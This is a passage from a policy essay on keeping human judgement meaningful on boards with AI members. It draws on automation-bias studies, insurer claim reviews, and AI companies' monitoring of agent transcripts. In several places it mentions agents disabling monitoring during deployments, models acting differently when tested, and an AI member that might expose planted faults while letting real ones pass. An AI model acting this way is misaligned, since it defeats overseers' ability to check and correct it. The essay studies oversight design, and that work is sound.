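Newer experiments found a much larger effect. According to TecnoAndroid, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released a study in July 2026 that tested 3,132 people in five experiments. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. Those who saw a deliberately wrong hint from an AI were far less likely to say they didn't know, and their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled.

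No company would keep an adviser that was always wrong, so these figures are close to the worst case. The loss of "I don't know" matters more for a board. A director who realises she doesn't understand a proposal can ask for another month or a second valuation, and five directors who do so can stop a bad deal without finding its flaw. Directors have no occasion to ask if an AI always gives them a plausible answer.

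Expertise offers only limited protection. The Transmitter reports a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people are too few to prove much, and if the researchers picked them for their high unaided scores, some decline would be likely even if the tool had no effect. Still, a tool can distract the most skilled readers even when it helps the average one, and a company that replaces its directors' own preparation with an AI briefing may do the most harm to the director whose judgement it most needs.

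Directors might also lose the ability to judge. Mitchell and colleagues start with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that as a system becomes able to do more, its human operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails. They cite studies in which heavy users of AI became less vigilant and thought less critically. They also describe experienced programmers who relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that its code was correct if it passed the tests.

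The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. The paper argues for a position, and it describes one of its more striking examples, a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, as initial evidence. A decline over years is also hard to reproduce in an afternoon's experiment. Programmers use agents all day, whereas most directors meet a few times a year and exercise their judgement elsewhere in between. A full-time executive who also sits on the board is more exposed. A board could test for such a decline by having its human directors prepare one decision a year without AI and comparing their work with earlier years.

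### When people overrule the machine

People do correct machines in some settings. The World Economic Forum's article describes a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time, or roughly 640 times, and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. The tool alone would have missed hundreds of confirmed blood clots, according to the article.

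So a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove rubber-stamping. A board that rejects only 2% of an AI system's proposals could be catching nearly all the bad ones, though an inspector might think the directors weren't checking. But the radiologists' figure leaves out the errors they accepted. If the tool had made 1,000 mistakes and they had corrected 560, the overrides would look just as good and 440 patients would still have a wrong result. Counting accepted errors requires someone who knows the right answers independently, as the designer of a seeded test does.

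*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* had such a reference. Researchers ran an AI system on scans from 3,316 patients with suspected clots in the lungs, and other readers then re-examined the cases to establish the correct diagnosis. The radiologists' original reports had missed 60 clots and raised 9 false alarms, while the AI missed 23 clots and raised 2 false alarms. On these scans, always accepting the radiologist's reading in a disagreement would have produced more errors than always accepting the AI's.

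In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study at three hospitals, radiologists and the AI together made 7 errors, compared with 29 for radiologists alone and 43 for the AI alone. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms, while the radiologists more often missed a clot, so each could catch the other's mistakes. A human director and an AI member could help each other in the same way if they make different kinds of mistakes, but five directors who have all read the same AI-written briefing probably couldn't.

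How often people need to override a machine depends on how accurate it is. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared one vendor's tool with reports that radiologists had checked. The tool's findings differed completely from the report in 52.3% of cases and partly in another 31.7%. A radiologist who overrode that tool in only 2% of cases would be accepting many mistakes. No single override rate can therefore serve as a legal standard for meaningful human involvement.

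Radiologists can look at the scan themselves, and they have years of training on cases whose outcomes they could eventually learn. A director usually sees a summary that somebody else prepared, and may never find out whether the rejected alternative would have been better. If a board wants its humans to catch errors as radiologists do, it should give them some evidence that hasn't passed through the AI system, such as the original contracts or a conversation with the managers of a factory it plans to close.

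*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while combinations did better at creating content. Combinations tended to gain when the humans alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better. The three-hospital study fits this pattern, since its radiologists made fewer errors than the AI.

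The experiments they reviewed used older systems. As AI improves, there will be fewer tasks on which humans alone outperform AI alone, and those are the tasks on which adding people helped most. Almost none of the experiments resembled a group that discusses a proposal and votes, so the results don't mean that a human quorum would make decisions worse. But anyone who defends a human-presence rule by claiming that humans plus AI always beat AI alone needs better evidence.

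People sometimes ignore a machine because they have goals it doesn't serve. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied negotiations among several people who could use an AI system as an adviser that proposed moves, a coach that commented on their own moves, or a delegate that acted for them. They bypassed the AI in 45–57% of turns. When they used an adviser or a coach, they often altered its suggestions to suit their relations with the other players, which somewhat reduced their material gains. The delegate earned more because nobody softened its proposals.

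The contrast with the 86% in the Anthropic trial probably has to do with who did the work. A negotiator could easily make an offer without help, whereas the analysts had handed the analysis to the agent and would have had to challenge it or redo it. Players who preferred using AI reported 25% more mental effort than those who preferred to play alone, which suggests people turn to AI when a task is hard. Board papers are long and often difficult, so directors may be more like the analysts than the negotiators. The human quorum would protect the wish to keep good relations with a supplier or a union only if directors could still make a counterproposal without the AI.

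### Real stakes

Directors have more reason and more opportunity to check an AI system's advice than a participant who spends an hour on a fictional farm in an experiment. An experimenter can't expose participants to the threat of a lawsuit, whereas directors may have to defend a decision years later, and some would lose their jobs or their reputation if it went badly. Directors can also postpone a vote, hire a second adviser or call a former colleague.

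Higher stakes may help less than this suggests. In some of their tests, Quattrociocchi and his co-authors paid people for right answers and penalised them for wrong ones, but this only slightly weakened the effect of the wrong hints. Incentives make people try harder, but someone who already feels sure has little reason to check. Fear of liability could also push directors towards the AI, because a director who wrongly overrules it has more to explain than one who followed the official forecast.

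In other respects, a real board may be more exposed to influence than the people in experiments. Researchers chose the agent's preference by tossing a coin and told it not to misrepresent the data. A company's management might choose the supplier, write the agent's instructions and have a large bonus that depends on the outcome. The agent would then always push the board in the same direction. A director might also work with one assistant for three years, through dozens of correct forecasts, before it made a serious mistake.

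Short laboratory tasks can therefore show that people sometimes adopt a machine's choice without realising it, and which conditions make this more likely, but a drafter can't learn from them what percentage of a board's decisions would really be its own. A company could get a better estimate by running the coin-flip design on its own directors, for instance by having an assistant recommend one of two equally good suppliers at random. It would need the directors' consent in advance, and it should choose decisions where either option would do.

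### How a minority's share affects what it says

A human-presence rule sets how many humans take part, so the most relevant experiment would vary both the number of humans among AI members and how the group decides. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) ran a similar experiment with women and men in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*. They formed groups of five with different numbers of women and asked each group to agree on how to distribute income, either by majority or unanimously.

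Women who were outnumbered under majority rule spoke less than their share and had less authority. The gap disappeared under majority rule when women were numerous. It also disappeared when women were few but the decision had to be unanimous, presumably because the men couldn't finish without them. A minority's voice therefore depended on the voting rule as well as on how many seats it held.

These groups are a weak analogy for humans among AI systems. The women faced expectations about who should speak and who knows about money, which they and the men had learned over a lifetime. An AI system has no such upbringing, although it may reproduce some of the patterns in human writing. A human director might have higher status than the AI members, since she can be sued and they can't. The men in a group were also separate people, five at most, while four AI members may be copies of one model.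 And a chairperson can limit how long an AI member speaks, or have it submit its opinion in writing, without offending anyone.

The effect of a voting rule on the discussion, as well as on the count, may carry over to boards. If four AI members need the support of only one of five human directors, they can concentrate on whoever is easiest to persuade and ignore the rest, but if they need all five, they have to answer every objection. A board could require the support of all its human directors for a few reserved decisions, such as replacing its AI supplier or giving AI members more votes. This would also give each human director a veto, including one who was relaying an AI system's instructions.

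## Human review inside organisations and how it can be audited

Experiments can't show how people behave after years of approving a machine's output at work, but a few organisations have records of it. Over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published these figures in 2023 from internal documents it reviewed with The Capitol Forum.

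Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software checked whether each test or treatment was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software sent the claim to a doctor, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

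Reviewing 300,000 denials would take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors do examine claims before rejecting them, and that nobody loses care because the reviews happen after treatment. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. The claim about faster payment is hard to accept because Cigna estimated in one of its own presentations that adding a nerve test to the list would reject 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. Until then, it had been paying every claim for that test without review.

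The documents include the number of denials but not how often a doctor disagreed with the software, so they can't be used to calculate an override rate. Appeals are a poor substitute because few patients file them. Insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to federal data cited in an OPB broadcast transcript. Even a perfect success rate among those appeals would reveal little about the other denials. Appeals can also be slow. One patient, himself a physician, contested the denial of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

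The time records were more useful. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were truly rubber-stamping the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023) describes a suit in which patients cite the 1.2-second average as evidence that nobody assessed their claims individually. Cigna had collected the data for its own use and sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of cases handled. A company that expected an audit might stop keeping such records, so a human-presence rule would have to require companies to keep them.

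Similar figures from public agencies are scarce. Cigna is also an imperfect comparison for a board, because its software applied a fixed list and its doctors handled thousands of small claims, while directors make a few large decisions. But a board would have the same financial reason to approve quickly.

### What people still review at AI companies

AI companies resemble a board with AI members more closely, because their AI agents already plan and carry out much of the research. Pistillo and colleagues collected what these companies have published about human review and used it to make some estimates. A transcript here is the record of one agent's work session.

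| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week | Anthropic |
| People review about 50 of them a week | Anthropic |
| Monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand | Anthropic, for its most-used internal platform |
| Agents produce 50–100 million transcripts a week | Apollo's inference |
| People review 0.00005–0.0001% of transcripts | Apollo's inference |
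| OpenAI's monitors escalate 0.001–0.01% of coding sessions for review | Apollo's inference from OpenAI's reporting |

Apollo calculates the total number of transcripts by dividing the 100,000 flagged ones by the rate at which monitors flag transcripts. Its headline figure, that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, leaves a wide margin for error. People review about 1 in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts.

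Such a low share doesn't prove that oversight is poor. The figure covers only dedicated safety reviewers, not engineers who check an agent's work as part of their jobs, and 50 well-chosen transcripts could reveal more than 50,000 random ones. But AI systems choose the transcripts, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the steps in which AI summarises them and people review them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Outsiders therefore don't know how well people review the transcripts they read.

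The reviewers also depend on what the agents tell them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI. According to the analysis, an agent submits its code with its own account of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept the stated intent. Over months, reviewers also come to judge what is normal by the code and tests that agents have written. Something similar could happen on a board if an AI system wrote the minutes and directors then relied on them to check its next proposal.

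Human review has become the constraint on Anthropic's coding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This delay gives a company a strong reason to ask less of its reviewers.

An incident at OpenAI shows that slow action can follow a quick review. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. An inspector should therefore measure how long an objection takes to have an effect, as well as how soon somebody reads the warning.

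Apollo finds that chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and similar senior staff still decide whether to take consequential steps. Its evidence is published company policies, which show who holds the authority but not how much thought they give to an agent's recommendation. The policies also have gaps. Help Net Security reports that a named role can approve putting a model into temporary use before an audit is complete, but the public record names nobody who can withdraw it. The companies may have assigned that job internally.

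### Three disclosures about reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to draw up a common format for reporting on this. For authorisation, they propose that companies disclose which decisions are reserved for people, the share of deliberately flawed proposals that people override, and every case in which an agent took a reserved decision. Companies would report to the government, the public or both, and outsiders would check the results. No law requires these disclosures yet.

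The list of decisions that require human approval could include approving a large training run, deploying a model inside the company, or shutting down agents. Anthropic says it may require human approval for "certain decisions" as its agents take on more research, but it hasn't named them. Apollo also suggests listing any decision to weaken the oversight of agents, which is easy to overlook because it looks like routine maintenance. If a company leaves it out, an agent could switch off a monitor without making any decision on the list. For the same reason, a board should reserve for humans any changes to its AI members' access and voting rights.

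A report that no agent took a reserved decision could mean that none did, or that nobody noticed. The second is a real possibility, since OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. An inspector could check the report the way an accountant matches payments with invoices, by looking for the human authorisation behind every deployment in the computer logs. Any deployment without one would need explaining. The inspector would need logs that the agents can't edit.

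Only the disclosure about flawed proposals, of the three, measures judgement. Apollo wants it partly because of the trial in which analysts chose the option their agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it has run similar tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors, planting failures in real agent transcripts. Apollo knows of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

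### Planting faults among real cases

Seeded tests are already routine in some high-risk work. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens while they check real luggage, and measures how often staff notice them. American clinical laboratories face sanctions if they don't analyse test samples, whose correct results only the tester knows, alongside samples from real patients.

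Inspectors can test baggage screeners with a planted weapon because there is a definite right answer, but nobody can say for certain that a merger is a mistake. An inspector testing a board would therefore have to plant a fault that no careful director could defend, such as a valuation that counts one factory twice or a supplier secretly owned by the manager proposing the contract. This would show whether directors check what they approve, but not whether they have good strategic judgement. The inspector would have to reveal the fault before the company acted on it, and the directors would have to consent to such tests when they joined.

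A board could catch every fault by rejecting everything, so the inspector would need to include in the test some sound proposals that she had checked herself. She should also record each director's view before the discussion. Otherwise one alert director could catch the faults for four who never read the papers, and the board would fail its next test if that director were ill.

The result of the vote can mislead in the other direction, by understating how many faults the humans catch. If four AI members vote for a flawed proposal and each of five humans objects with probability 0.8, the board rejects it only about a third of the time. An inspector who looked only at the outcome would conclude that the humans missed two-thirds of the faults, although each human had caught four-fifths of them.

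People are also likely to check more carefully when they suspect a test, so Apollo warns that these tests plausibly overstate how many real faults reviewers catch. This is mainly a problem if people can recognise the tests, for instance because the tests always arrive in the week before an annual inspection. If directors can't tell which proposals are tests, they have to treat every proposal as a possible test, which would improve their work on the real ones. As a rough check, the inspector could compare the time directors spend on tests with the time they spend on real proposals, since a large difference suggests that they had guessed which were tests.

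The AI members could also distort the test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions research by Apollo and OpenAI that found models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. An AI member that recognised a planted fault might point it out to the humans while letting a real one pass. To test the humans, an inspector should collect their views before the AI members comment.

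### How many tests it takes

Suppose that reviewers catch all of 60 planted faults. They may still miss some faults, and the usual way to express the remaining doubt is a 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate that the result hasn't made implausible. If reviewers really missed 4.9% of faults, they would catch 60 in a row only 5% of the time. The bound is therefore about 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

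A single miss in the 60 raises it to about 7.7%. The calculation assumes that the faults are equally hard to find and that catching one doesn't make the next easier to catch. With fewer tests, even a perfect score is weak evidence.

| Planted faults, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

An insurer could easily run 300 tests. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, so 300 planted claims would have added only 0.25% to the doctor's workload. But if an inspector wanted to run 60 tests in a year on a board that makes 60 decisions a year, the board would face one invented proposal for every real one. Six tests a year would be tolerable, but 60 tests would then take ten years, by which time the board would probably have new directors and quite different AI members.

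The inspector could instead plant six faults at each of ten similar boards and pool the results. That gives 60 tests in a year, but it measures the average board. If nine boards caught every fault and the tenth missed three of its six because its directors barely read their papers, the pooled miss rate would be only 5%. The inspector should therefore run further tests at any board that misses a fault.

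If all ten boards use the same AI system to summarise their papers, planting the same fault at each board could produce ten misses with a single cause, because a summary that hides the fault from one board will probably hide it from the others. The 60 tests would then provide much less information than 60 independent ones.

### What else an inspector can look at

Because so few tests are available for a single board, an inspector also has to rely on weaker evidence, such as time spent. Time spent can show only that a review was too short. Nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a director who keeps a document open for 40 minutes may not be reading it.

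Minutes are useful if they record specific questions, because a real question tends to leave traces elsewhere, such as an email from the finance department or a change to the contract. A sentence saying that the directors discussed the proposal in detail could be copied from a template into the minutes of any meeting.

*Drafts written before AI advice* are better, because the inspector can compare a director's initial view with her vote. If the AI disagreed with her draft 20 times and she changed her mind 19 times, the inspector has good reason to ask why. Directors could defeat this check by writing that they have no firm view, or by asking another chatbot for the draft. Having them write it by hand in the meeting room would at least prevent them from using a chatbot.

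Dissent shows that a director was willing to say no, and if it stopped or changed a proposal, it also shows that she could affect the outcome. But if an inspector expected a certain number of no votes, a board could supply them on trivial items. The radiologists who rarely overrode their AI tool were usually right when they did, which is another reason against setting a quota.

*Interviews* work best on facts that a director should have checked herself, since the analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated their agent's arguments fluently. It also matters who chooses the interviewees. In a pilot at OpenAI, Apollo may speak only with employees OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.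 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

*Signed attestations* prove little about whether a director exercised judgement, but they make a lie easier to punish. A computer log could disprove a director's signed statement that she read the contract and recorded a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, whereas a court could not easily test a statement that she "exercised independent judgement". Directors who had to sign sixty identical forms a year would soon sign them without thinking.

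*Whistleblowers* can reveal what a company's records omit. Former Cigna employees explained to ProPublica how the doctors approved denials in batches, which wasn't clear from the spreadsheet alone. An insider's account may also be too general to settle a particular case. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and warned that the industry wasn't being careful enough. His warning is a reason to inspect OpenAI, but it doesn't establish that anyone there approved a given decision without properly reviewing it. A reporting line is also of little use if complaints go to the executive they are about.

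An inspector should give most weight to evidence that people created before they knew the result and that somebody else can check, such as a reliably dated draft, and less to a polished explanation written a year later.

### Who would inspect, and what they could do

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed an accord at the White House committing to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

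Both companies have also promised "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first and will pay it directly for the work. The two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a number of evaluators have argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might still report honestly, but it could lose its commercial relationship with Anthropic if its findings embarrass the company.

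OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, and presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. Going by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations' assignments concern models, training and safeguards, and none involves testing whether the executives who approve a deployment have formed their own view. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

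Outside reviewers can see material that the public can't. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared an unpublished supplement that included its internal review of the risk report in question. But a company can also end up giving less access than planned. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR's later assessment of Anthropic, the most extensive so far, had to leave out most of the decisive evidence, and that a planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety was dropped midway. They doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

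| Who inspects | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor or evaluator whom the company chooses | What the company agrees to show | Publish criticism, within the contract |
| Customers and other private plaintiffs | What a court orders the company to produce | Win damages or a court order |
| State regulator or attorney general | What the law lets them demand | Seek fines or court orders |
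| Dedicated inspector under a human-presence rule | Records, meetings and the results of seeded tests, if the law says so | Whatever penalties the law provides |

California has gone furthest among the public authorities. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over what its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called a loss of control in 80 incidents, ITPro reports. The suit shows that a state can act without a company's consent, although a court hasn't yet decided whether California is right. But California sued after the incidents had happened, whereas an inspector who planted faults would be trying to find inattentive reviewers before they missed a real one.

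States may also lose some power over AI companies. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic has been circulating. By his account, the bill would bar states from requiring independent evaluations of AI companies, and would let the federal government halt a model's training for only 45 days at a time, after proving an imminent risk to a single court in Washington. Wiblin is a critic of the draft, and it may change before anyone introduces it. If it became law in that form, an inspector for AI companies would need federal authority.

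A human-presence rule would work better if the regulator appointed an inspector, funded by a general levy on companies, so that no company could dismiss her for an unwelcome finding. She would need the right to choose whom she interviews, submit test proposals without the chair's knowledge, and copy records before the company can edit them.

Her sanctions should match what her evidence proves. If she proves that an AI system attended in a director's place, the company has broken the rule, and she could seek a fine large enough to make up for the low odds of detection, or ask a court to cancel the decision where insiders profited from it. Missing a planted fault shows only that directors were careless once, and doesn't make any real decision invalid. She could then test the board again within a few months and, if it failed again, suspend its AI members' votes on reserved decisions until it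 passed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognise fatigue and rotating them to protect their attention, and a board that kept failing might need different directors.
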